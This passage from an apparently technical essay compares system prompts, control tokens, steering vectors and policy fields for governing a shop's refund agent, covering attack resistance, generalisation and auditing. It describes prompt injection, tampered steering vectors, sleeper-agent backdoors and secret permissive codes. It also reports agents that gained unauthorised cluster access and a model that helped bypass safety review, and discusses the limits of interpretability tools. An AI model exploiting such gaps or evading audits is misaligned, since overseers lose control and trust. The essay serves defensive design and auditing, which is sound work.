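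Structured inputs have a similar weakness. If a moderation filter chooses the control code based on the customer's message, the customer has some influence over the code. Customers' messages can also influence the vectors from the most accurate version of HyperSteer and the features that MANCELLE-3B predicts for itself.

Direct access to the model is a more serious threat. Castillo and colleagues found that attacks on MANCELLE-3B's hidden states weakened its steering channel, which was built in during pretraining, about as much as they weakened steering added to a finished model. Someone with the same access could also switch off attention gates or replace an adapter.

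A customer rarely has such access, but the agent itself might get it. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, they also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and protecting the policy and its enforcement from it. The shop's agent should therefore have no permission to edit the file or service that supplies its refund limit, whatever form the limit takes.

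### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Existing studies change too many things at once to show which design resists attack best. Castillo and colleagues compared steering through a channel with steering through text, but they steered only topics, and the text had no special authority. Shilov and colleagues came much closer to the comparison needed by giving every defence the same base model, goals and attack budget. However, they compared ways of marking authority and kept the policy in text.

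A decisive experiment would use one refund agent, with the same refund limit, card rule and tools in every version. One version would have a text policy and training in the role ranking. Another would have the same text with authority labels. The others would receive the policy through learned control tokens or a separate channel. Each would train on the same refund conversations with the same amount of computation.

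The attackers would also need equal budgets. The researchers could test every trained attacker on every version, as Shilov and colleagues did. They would report customers' attacks separately from attacks through the courier's page, and give a separate result for each of the four routes. They would count wrongful payments, because an alarming reply that moves no money does less damage. They would also count the legitimate refunds that the agent refused, so that a version couldn't score well by refusing everyone.

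Small differences would take many attempts to detect. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a fixed attack works less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 failures in a row, and showing less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. The result would apply only to the attackers tested. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite evaluation can establish security, because attackers can adapt after seeing the defence.

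Testing the separate channel would be expensive because a fair comparison needs two models pretrained on the same data, one with the channel and one without. Both must be good enough to run an agent, and MANCELLE-3B probably isn't. The experiment would be worth running if cheaper tests showed that customers could still defeat labelled text. If labelled text resisted both imitation and forgery as well as control tokens did, the shop would have little security reason to give up a policy that its staff can read.

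## Does control extend to policies absent from training?

A shop changes its policy far more often than it retrains its agent. Suppose the agent's training covered refund limits from $50 to $500, along with fields that allow or forbid discounts and address changes. A later policy that training didn't cover is a held-out policy, and it can be new in three ways:

- It can put a new value in a known field, such as a refund limit of $230 when training happened to skip that figure.
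- It can combine known fields in a new way. Perhaps the shop now forbids discounts but allows address changes, and training included each setting but never both at once.
- It can contain a rule for which no field exists. If the shop stops refunding gift cards, a format without a gift card field has nowhere to put the rule.

The designs differ in how much work each change requires:

| Design | New value | New combination | Rule with no field |
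|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| One control code for a whole policy | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain |
| Control tokens or steering vectors, one set per rule | Build a new set | Learn to compose | Build a new set |
| Policy vector | Nothing, within the trained range | Learn to compose | Add a field and retrain |
| Features in a pretrained channel | No place for an amount | Learn to compose | Approximate with existing features or pretrain again |
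| Adapter generated from text | Generate again | Generate again | Generate again |

"Nothing" means that the operator doesn't have to train anything. The agent may still fail to follow the new policy.

### A new number in a known field

The most direct evidence on numerical limits comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In these experiments, unsafe actions incur penalties, and the agent receives a limit on its total penalty as an input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that adapts to limits absent from training without retraining the agent. The method learns to estimate how the agent would perform under those limits, and it beat the comparison methods on both safety and task performance.

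*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a simpler baseline agent that receives the cost limit alongside its observations and learns by imitating recorded behaviour. This agent adapted somewhat to limits within the range of its data. When the limit exceeded the highest cost in the data, its actual cost rose sharply in one task and its reward fell in the others. The paper's own method stayed safe beyond that range. An agent trained with policy vectors containing limits from $50 to $500 would therefore probably handle a limit of $230, but the shop should test it carefully before setting a limit of $2,000.

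A language model has seen many dollar amounts in pretraining, so a new figure in a system prompt is rarely a problem. But a model can accept text without using it. *DexJoCo* (2026) tested a robot-control model that takes instructions in words and had trained on entering the digits 1 to 5 on an iPad. The model entered "2" about 35% of the time, even when the instruction asked for "1" or "4". When asked for "4", it entered the right digit only 11.3% of the time. With so few instructions to learn from, the model barely distinguished between them. The normalised mutual information between instruction and output was 0.015, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other).

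### A new combination of known fields

Training usually covers only some of the possible combinations. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how well control methods handle the rest, using reviews labelled with attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. A model might train on positive reviews in the past tense and negative reviews in the present tense, then have to write a negative review in the past tense.

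The test had three versions. The easiest withheld one combination at a time from training. A harder one withheld half of the combinations, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in the two halves differed as much as possible. The hardest kept only enough combinations for each attribute to appear in training. The table gives the average accuracy across attributes, first for combinations in training and then for new ones.

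| Method | One withheld | Half withheld | Most withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL's control codes | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| Trained prefixes, learned jointly | 83.8% → 80.4% | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| Attributes learned separately, then merged | 84.8% → 55.6% | 85.5% → 49.5% | 87.8% → 51.5% |
| Llama 2, prompted with five examples | 62.6% → 40.8% | 63.0% → 42.1% | 62.8% → 43.0% |
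| ChatGPT, prompted with five examples | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

Control codes worked fairly well on new combinations when training covered most combinations, but the drop in performance grew from about 4 points to 12 as coverage shrank. Learning each attribute separately gave the best results on familiar combinations but a very large drop on new ones. Peng and colleagues had the same problem with control tokens until they trained the rules together. The prompted models are from 2023 and performed poorly throughout, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

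Training a model to recombine attributes helps somewhat. Zhong and colleagues added a step in which the model updates on one batch of examples and then trains on examples that recombine the same attributes. This improved accuracy on new combinations in 94.4% of cases, but never by more than 3.64 points. An operator would also want every rule to hold at once, which is a stricter test than average accuracy because a response that gets one of two attributes right still scores 50% on average accuracy.

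Text commands can also work well in combinations absent from training. In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) trained the small model GPT-2 on commands asking for a topic and a length. On news articles, it satisfied both requirements 61.2% of the time after training on every combination, and 59.3% of the time on combinations left out of training. On restaurant and shop reviews, the figures were 54.7% and 53.7%. The result depended on the method, since success on news articles fell from 91.4% to 54.8% for unseen combinations when a separate classifier steered the writing towards the command instead.

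Text descriptions can also omit information. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models* (2025) compared image generators that received an explicit field for every attribute with generators that received a description. On new combinations of attributes, one type of generator did worse with descriptions. Another type did about equally well with either (39.4% accuracy against 39.5%), but its accuracy fell to 15.0% when the descriptions left out attributes, for example by calling a small red circle "a small circle". With explicit fields, such an omission is easy to spot because the colour field is empty.

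### Letting software do the lookup

In these experiments the model had to express several attributes in one piece of writing, whereas an agent usually has to find the one field that governs its next action. *Typed Policy Rails*, an unsigned website reporting a series of small experiments, tested the second task with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters.

Each policy had three bits, which specified whether the model could obey an instruction in a piece of text, use the information in it, or quote it. For example, 101 allowed obeying and quoting but not using. The model also received labels for the text's source and for the operation the text called for. If *p* is the policy and *o* is a list with a 1 for the attempted operation and 0 elsewhere, the answer is:

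allowed = *p*₁*o*₁ + *p*₂*o*₂ + *p*₃*o*₃

For policy 101 and an attempt to quote, this gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the model should go ahead.

The experiment kept the model frozen and trained only vectors added to the token embeddings. With the raw policy bits as input, the model gave exactly the right output 4.8% of the time. *Technical Overview*, a companion page, breaks this down into 5.6% for policies in training and 0% for the held-out policy, 101. In a smaller test, the model memorised its training examples perfectly but scored only 26.1% on new examples with the same policies. It had not learned the lookup at all, so its failure on the held-out policy is unsurprising.

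In the successful version, a program looked up the bit for the attempted operation and marked the relevant stretch of text as allowed or denied. The model needed only three trained vectors (2,688 numbers in total), one for each mark and one for unmarked text. Its score rose to 100%, including on policy 101. In a later test with new wordings, reversing the marks lowered the score from 100% to 0%, which shows that the model's behaviour depended on them.

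In the shop's case, the policy vector might allow refunds, forbid discounts and allow address changes. When a customer asks for a discount, software checks the discount field and marks the request as denied. It can handle the refund limit the same way, comparing $140 with $230 and passing only the result to the model. Because the model only receives "allowed" or "denied", it never has to handle a new combination of rules. The perfect score on policy 101 therefore shows that the work is divided well between the software and the model, and isn't evidence that the model can generalise.

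The evidence is thin. Each experiment was run only once, all the models came from one family, and the results have no named author. The method that failed is also narrow, since adding vectors to a frozen model gives it little opportunity to learn a new calculation. A separate learned module with 29,792 parameters did learn the lookup, including for policy 101. But on a broader test, it scored 44.8% and 43.8% when the requests used new wording, while the software lookup still scored 100%.

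The software lookup also requires identifying which operation a piece of text is attempting, and the experiments supplied the correct operation. When the site's developers tried to detect the operation from the model's hidden states, accuracy was 61.5% on new wordings. This is less of a problem for tool calls, because a call to the payment tool includes the action and the amount, so the tool could reject a forbidden payment. The mark would still be useful because it could help the agent avoid promising a customer a forbidden refund.

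### Identifiers, logic and language

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the closely related question of whether an agent can carry out tasks that were absent from training. They have mainly described the tasks with an arbitrary identifier for each task, with a logical formula, or in words.

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared agents instructed with sentences and agents instructed with identifiers in a 3D environment based on the game Doom. An identifier works like a control code that stands for a whole policy. With simple instructions, such as going to a green torch, both kinds of agent succeeded about 80% of the time on the training tasks. When pairs of instructions were joined with "and", the agent given sentences succeeded 97% of the time on the compound tasks it had trained on and 83% on new ones made from familiar words. The agent given identifiers succeeded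 24% of the time on the compound tasks it had trained on, and it could not attempt new ones because they had no trained identifier.

Part of the agent's success with language came from knowledge of related words. With a sentence encoder pretrained on other text, the agent still succeeded 66% of the time when Chan and colleagues replaced a word in each simple instruction with a synonym absent from the agent's training. The results come from only two training runs per method.

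Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested a more informative kind of code in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to compress each instruction into a vector and reconstruct it without error, so the vector contained everything in the instruction. They then withheld from training every instruction with the word "red" in its first half. The table gives the average number of instructions an agent completed in 100 steps.

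| Input | Instructions in training | New instructions with "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Vector with the same information | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Random actions | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Agents instructed in language lost more than half of their performance on the new instructions but still did about ten times as well as agents given the vector. Agents given identifiers matched or beat those given sentences when there were few instructions, but did worse as the number grew. A policy code can therefore contain all the right information in a form that the agent cannot reuse.

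These results are stronger evidence against opaque codes than against policy fields, which keep each part of a policy separate. The study's closest equivalent to fields was an unordered list of the words in each instruction. Agents with this input learned faster at first but levelled off at around 8 instructions per episode. A list containing "red", "blue", "ball" and "cube" doesn't specify which object is red. A shop would have the same problem if its fields listed a $200 limit and a $50 limit without linking one to refunds and the other to discounts.

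Logical formulas can keep such links. Linear temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The shop's approval rule for a large refund could become:

(not pay) until approved

*DeepLTL* (2024) converts a formula into sequences of conditions to reach or avoid, and trains one agent to follow such sequences, so the agent can attempt formulas it has never seen. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues designed a network that also encodes the logical structure within each condition, and found strong generalisation across several environments. According to a 2025 version of the paper, an agent that has learned to achieve *a* and to achieve *b* can use what it knows about "and" to achieve both, whereas earlier methods treated every combination as a separate goal.

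Software can do part of this work too. In *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a symbolic program breaks a formula into simple tasks and gives them to the neural network one at a time. This is a precedent for the division of labour in *Typed Policy Rails*, although the network here carries out tasks instead of checking permissions.

Writing policies in logic or natural language does not guarantee that an agent will generalise to new ones. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) found that agents needed a special training objective, based on analogies between similar tasks, to follow unseen instructions well. A formula can also refer only to conditions that the system can already recognise. The shop could write "not refund_gift_card", but someone would still have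 to give the system a way to tell whether an order was paid for with a gift card.

### A rule with no field

Zhang, Glass and He also compared codes and commands on topics absent from training. The codes could not specify these topics because the list of codes was fixed. With commands, GPT-2 wrote about the new topic 22.2% of the time, compared with 96.7% for familiar topics and 0.9% without a command. Training on other news collections with different topics doubled the figure to 44.8%. Some failures showed partial understanding. When asked for world news, which it had not trained on, the model wrote about sport but mentioned several countries.

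GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019, so a more relevant test for an operator is whether a modern model can follow a new safety policy. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) used a method called CoSAlign to train models to follow "safety configs", descriptions in the system prompt of what a deployment allows and forbids.

The risk taxonomy has eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A config can allow any of the 256 (2⁸) possible subsets, and ten templates turn each subset into text. For each training prompt, software chose four configs that differed in how their permissions related to the risks in the prompt. A scoring rule gave possible responses a small penalty for each allowed risk, a medium one for not answering, and a large one for each forbidden risk. The researchers then used 122,000 pairs of responses to train the model to prefer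 those with lower penalties. They kept three categories, weapons, drugs and sexual content, out of training.

To measure the result, they multiplied two judgements of each response:

score = average of (helpfulness × safety)

Helpfulness runs from 0 to 1. Safety is +1 if the response complies with the config and −1 if it doesn't. A very helpful response therefore scores close to 1 if the config allows it and close to −1 if the config forbids it, while a refusal scores 0. "Unseen" configs in the table involve the three withheld categories.

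| Model and training | Seen configs | Unseen configs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, config in the prompt | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, config and five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o, config in the prompt | 0.264 | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o after the first stage of CoSAlign | 0.361 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after CoSAlign | 0.408 | 0.293 |

CoSAlign raised Llama's score by 0.226 on seen configs (from 0.182 to 0.408) and by 0.202 on unseen ones (from 0.091 to 0.293), so about nine-tenths of the improvement carried over. The unseen configs seem to be harder for reasons other than their absence from training, because Llama also scored lower on them without CoSAlign, when neither set had been in its training.

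The new categories still appeared in familiar templates, so they were only mildly novel. The researchers therefore also had specialists write five policies for realistic uses, with 40 test prompts each. One, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Human reviewers rated 77.0% of the trained Llama's responses as helpful and compliant, and 8.0% as helpful but in violation of the policy. The best comparable method without a human filter scored 64.0% and 19.0%. Both the trained Llama and an ordinary fine-tuned Llama did worst on prompts where the policy allowed only part of the request. A customer message asking for both a refund and a forbidden discount would present the same difficulty.

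### Recognising violations of a new policy

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, CSRM, to score other models' responses against a written policy. Developers can use these scores in training. The paper tests whether a model can recognise violations of a new policy, which is easier than following the policy while completing a task.

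The researchers wanted CSRM to read the policy instead of relying on a fixed idea of harm. For each training conversation, another model invented one rule that would make the response a violation and one that wouldn't. Software added or dropped rules at random and worked out the new label, so the same response could be acceptable under one policy and unacceptable under the next. The researchers also created stricter and more lenient wordings of the same rule and trained CSRM to score a response lower under the stricter one.

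CSRM achieved an F1 score of 94.6% on responses to the prompts that the specialists wrote for CoSAlign, and 75.8% on DynaBench, which has longer and more logically complex policies. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that were violations with the share of violations that the model flagged.

| Model | Specialists' policies | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B, a standard safety classifier | 84.0% | 13.1% |
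| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CSRM without the invented rules | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| CSRM | 94.6% | 75.8% |

The full training raised the model's score on DynaBench by only 2.4 points. Training without the invented rules made the model worse, probably because it overfit to the policies in its training data. The safety classifier, which learned a fixed set of categories, failed almost completely. Models seem to need training on changing rules to follow new ones.

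Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues also found that explicitly allowing something reduced flagging far more than deleting the rule against it. With a rule in place, CSRM flagged 84.3% of the responses that broke it. Deleting the rule reduced this only to about 72%, while replacing it with explicit permission reduced it to about 14%. When the policy didn't address something, the model mostly fell back on common ideas of what is harmful. A shop that lifts a ban should therefore remove the old rule from the prompt and add a sentence allowing what was banned.

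Long written policies can also benefit from a lookup. Some DynaBench policies were too long for CSRM, so software first selected the 20 rules that best matched the conversation. Selecting ten was enough to include the relevant rules more than 90% of the time. Unlike a lookup by field name, however, a search by wording can miss a rule.

### Choosing a format for the next change

For a new refund limit, the shop does best with a field that software reads. Software can compare any two amounts, so it doesn't matter whether $230 or $2,000 was in the training data. Feeding a policy vector straight into the model is riskier, especially when its values fall outside the trained range. Software also handles new combinations of permissions reliably, as long as it can identify the action. When the model has to combine the fields itself, the operator needs training that covers many combinations and a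 separate test on combinations left out of that training.

Text is better suited to the gift card rule, because a model with suitable training has a good chance of applying a new sentence in the system prompt. Vectors and adapters can also be generated from new descriptions, but HyperSteer scored lower than text on unfamiliar ones. If no existing feature in Castillo and colleagues' pretrained channel matches gift cards, the operator can only approximate the rule.

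The shop could start by writing the gift card rule as a sentence and add a field for it later. Once engineers give the payment tool access to each order's payment method, software can check the gift card rule as easily as the refund limit. The rule about misleading customers would have to stay in text.

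## Can an auditor tell what the policy is and whether it works?

Suppose a customer complains that a shop's agent wrongly refused a refund, and the shop hires an auditor to find out why the agent refused. The auditor has four questions about the policy input the agent received that day. Can a person read it? Can software compare it with other versions? Can anyone test its effect for every combination of values it can take? Did it cause this refusal, or would the agent have refused anyway?

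| Policy input | Read it? | Compare versions? | Test every setting? | Show it governed an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Word by word | No, the possible wordings are endless | By rerunning the case without the rule |
| Named fields | Yes, with a list of their meanings | Exactly | Only if there are few fields, or software applies each one separately | From a log if software enforces them, otherwise by rerunning |
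| Learned control tokens | Not reliably | The numbers, but not their meaning | Only if there are few rules to switch on and off | By rerunning without the tokens |
| Steering vectors | Not reliably | The numbers, but not their meaning | No, the strength can take any value | By rerunning at strength 0 |
| Generated adapters | Only the source text | The source text word by word, the weights only as numbers | No, the source text can vary endlessly | By rerunning with an adapter generated without the rule |

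### Reading a prompt and predicting its effect

Reading a system prompt doesn't show an auditor what the model will do with it, though people often call text policies transparent because anyone can read them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where an auditor could easily have approved the prompt. In one, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review and legal oversight, which the paper traces to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". In the other, a prompt told the model to respond with "NO other text", and the model invented a file name for a tool call. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

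The researchers found these causes by experiment. Their system, CHIVE, works as follows:

1. It runs a model 30 times on the same prompt, and a second model flags any unexpected behaviour.
2. The second model edits the prompt to remove or change a suspected cause.
3. CHIVE runs the edited prompt 30 times and compares how often the behaviour occurs.
4. After 5 to 15 such experiments, a judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation.

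In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. An investigation costs about $1–2 in model fees, so a shop could afford one for every serious complaint. But the screening skips behaviour that occurs less than 30% of the time, and the researchers expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong.

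An agent's own explanation of why it refused is weak evidence, though asking for one would be easier. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so neither seemed to have special access to its own reasons. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered the hidden states of six reasoning models about to write a haiku, so that they would treat a different topic as the one requested. The models made up reasons to defend the injected topic.

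Experiments like CHIVE's also work for policies that nobody can read. An auditor can remove a control token, or set a steering vector's strength to 0, and run the case again. Text still has an advantage, because the auditor can delete one phrase and leave the rest, while a single vector trained on a whole policy has no phrases to delete.

### Putting learned prompts into words

Named fields are about as readable as text. If `refund_limit_usd` changes from 200 to 250, software can report that exact change. When the fields reach the model as a policy vector such as (200, 1, 0), the auditor also needs a list of what each position means.

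Learned control tokens have no such list, because training sets their numbers to whatever reduces the loss. The simplest way to read one is to find the vocabulary entry whose embedding has the highest dot product with it. Suppose the embedding of "approve" is (2, 0) and that of "decline" is (0, 2). The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.9) would both read as "approve", although the second is nearly as good a match for "decline".

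Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading such readings can be. They trained vectors to perform a task while staying close to the embeddings of a text they had chosen:

*L* = *L*(task) + *γ* × distance from the chosen text

They tested a version of GPT-2 with 62 unrelated texts on each of five classification tasks. On four of the tasks, the vectors read almost exactly like the chosen text, with at least 94% overlap, and accuracy fell by no more than 2%. A prompt that made the model correctly identify positive reviews could read as an instruction to do something else, or as computer code. The effect was stronger in larger models. Ordinary training wouldn't push the vectors toward a misleading text, but the experiment shows that a sensible reading is no evidence of what the vectors do.

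A model trained to translate the vectors into words does better. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this for sets of 20 learned vectors. When the vectors sorted text into five categories, the translations included 80% of the category names on average. They also added categories, so vectors for drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar were translated as those five plus harp, cello and banjo. If the vectors encoded a list of forbidden topics, similar mistakes would give an auditor a list with some bans missing and others made up.

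The researchers then used the translations as prompts for tasks such as summarising and writing questions. The translations did significantly better than chance, so they capture something about the task, but on average they kept only 32% of the original vectors' performance.

Some control tokens come with a readable record of their intended effect. Radevski and colleagues trained each of their tokens to imitate a written instruction. An auditor could read the instruction to learn what the engineers wanted, but would still have to test whether the token does it.

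### Describing hidden states and adapters

An auditor can also examine the model's hidden states while it works. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Software adds those states at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, before a question in ordinary English. Some of the training questions were about the other model's system prompt, which is close to what an auditor wants to know.

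In one test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. In another test, a model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Both results are improvements, but an auditor could hardly rely on a tool that misses about two in five hidden instructions.

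Details are hard to recover even from short texts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested what several methods could recover from a single hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B after the model had read at most 64 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, an activation oracle scored 0.38 for the gist and 0.47 for details. The paper's own method scored about 0.62 on both. A description might therefore mention a refund limit but give the wrong amount.

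The oracle's answers also come without a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, got more accurate answers and a more useful measure of confidence by having oracles score a list of possible answers. This would help an auditor who already suspects a particular rule, but it can't find a rule that isn't on the list. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to report a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is absent.

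Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn a hidden state *h* into a description and another to turn the description back into a hidden state *ĥ*. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

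The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the hidden states. The descriptions helped the researchers find faulty training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian. But the descriptions also contained false claims about the text at "a substantial rate". Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

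Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true, just as a tracking number identifies a parcel without describing what's inside. They worry that a regulator could treat a description as testimony, or its absence as proof of innocence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this gap from a similar system built by Chalnev. That system's descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at determining what the states contained.

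Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. Doing so only briefly at the end made them more accurate without adding much vagueness. However, the descriptions then became less likely to name a concept that the researchers had injected with a steering vector, which is what an auditor of steering vectors would want to find.

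A steering vector's name can be misleading too. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared vectors for 950 concepts with the features that a sparse autoencoder associates with the same concepts. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Part of the mismatch may come from the autoencoder, since its features are only approximate. Either way, an auditor can't confirm what a vector labelled "caution about refunds" does by breaking it down into features.

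Researchers have also tried to describe changes to a model's weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trained an adapter on many fine-tuned versions of one model, each paired with a question such as what topic it had learned. Adding this adapter to another fine-tuned version lets that version answer questions about how it differs from the original. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the differences between two models' hidden states and recovered the secret word for most of their test models. A single word is much simpler than a refund policy with limits and exceptions, so these results don't yet show that an auditor could check a generated adapter against its source document.

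The hardest test of such descriptions is whether they help anyone predict behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's response. Descriptions from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. All three tools had worked in earlier tests on models with planted secrets, which tend to stand out because nothing in the conversation mentions them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that hidden states contain enough information to reconstruct the input. A description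 that mentions the $200 limit may therefore show only that the limit was in the prompt.

### How many settings there are to test

Since reading is unreliable, the auditor has to test. With *n* yes-or-no fields there are 2ⁿ settings. The table uses 30 replies per setting, as in CHIVE, and a rate of one reply per second.

| Yes-or-no fields | Settings | Time to test one customer message |
|---|---|---|
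| 3 | 8 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.5 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 364 days |

Running tests in parallel would take less time, but the auditor also has to try many different messages. It is more practical to test every combination of values for each pair of fields, on the theory that most failures involve only one or two fields. Twenty fields form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so the auditor has 760 combinations to cover.

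Eight settings can cover every combination of values for any two of the 20 yes/no fields. In the first, every field is "no", which covers the case where both fields are "no". In the other seven, each field is "yes" exactly four times, and every field has a different set of four. There are 35 ways to choose four settings from seven, enough to give each of the 20 fields its own set. Any two fields are both "yes" at least once, because 4 + 4 is more than 7. Since their sets differ, each is also "yes" at least once when the other is "no".

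Groups of three need more settings. The 1,140 groups have eight combinations each, or 9,120 in all. A random setting has a one-in-eight chance of including any particular combination. After 100 random settings, the expected number of missing combinations is 9,120 × (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.014, so the auditor has probably covered them all. But the auditor could still miss a failure that requires four or more particular values.

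An auditor needs far fewer tests if software applies the fields one at a time. If the auditor can confirm from the code that the response to a discount request depends only on the discount field, they can ignore the other 19 when testing it. If every field works this way, testing all 20 takes 40 tests instead of about a million. The auditor can't rely on this when a model receives all 20 fields, because any of them might affect any reply. Numeric fields need extra tests near the boundary, such as refunds of $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01.

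### Secret codes and tampered vectors

An auditor who samples inputs will almost never find behaviour that only one secret input unlocks. A control code that switches on a permissive mode works like a backdoor, whatever its purpose. The unfiltered mode that Si and colleagues built for their company's testers had a legitimate use, but an outside auditor without the code would have seen only the safer behaviour. A code of eight letters and digits has 62⁸ possible values, or about 218 trillion. Even if the developer discloses every code it knows of and the auditor tests each one, that doesn't prove the list is complete.

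Further safety training may not remove a hidden mode either. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained deceptive "sleeper agent" models whose behaviour survived safety training (cited in Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026, *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*).

Steering vectors carry a similar risk when an operator gets them from someone else. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that vectors built from tampered examples raised the attack success rate by 19 to 51 percentage points, to between 20% and 55%, while behaviour on harmless requests looked almost unchanged.

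If an auditor recomputes such a vector from its examples and gets the same numbers, that confirms only that the vector was calculated correctly. Testing it on ordinary requests wouldn't reveal the problem either, so the auditor would need to test harmful requests with and without the vector. Removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction reversed about 82% of the increase in successful attacks, which gives operators a fairly good remedy if they know about the problem.

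### Linking a policy to one action

Even a well-tested policy may not have reached the agent when it refused the refund. Santos-Grueiro found that a summary can drop or weaken a rule. The shop's policy file is therefore weak evidence of what the agent received, so the shop should log the exact input and model version for each action. If it uses a steering vector, it should also log the vector, its layer and its strength.

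The log shows that the policy was present but not that it affected the agent's decision. To find out, the auditor can run the case 30 times with the rule and 30 times without it. If the agent refuses 29 times with the rule and 28 times without it, something else probably explains the refusal. If it refuses only 3 times without the rule, the rule probably mattered. The test still gives only a probability that the rule caused the original refusal, because the model samples its tokens at random. A policy engine outside the model can provide better evidence by logging the rule it used to block a payment.

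An auditor testing a steering vector should also try unrelated vectors of the same strength. *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested how steering affects a model's decisions about public policy. Vectors for irrelevant themes reversed the decisions at least as often as vectors for relevant ethical concepts. So if adding a "caution" vector makes an agent refuse a refund, the cause could be the disturbance to its hidden states rather than caution.

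All of this assumes that the shop keeps honest records. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules while a model is running. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but Ansari notes that this readiness depends on the deployer's cooperation. A dishonest deployer could lie about which model it runs or interfere with the system meant to prove it. An auditor who gets both the log and the model from the shop has the same problem, even if the policy is readable.

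## What is lost when a written policy becomes fields or code

Fields are easier to audit than prose partly because they contain less. The shop's third rule tells the agent to mention a delivery delay only if doing so would not mislead the customer. An engineer who has to turn this into a field might write:

```
mention_delay = (courier_status is "delayed") and (shop_status is not "lost")
```

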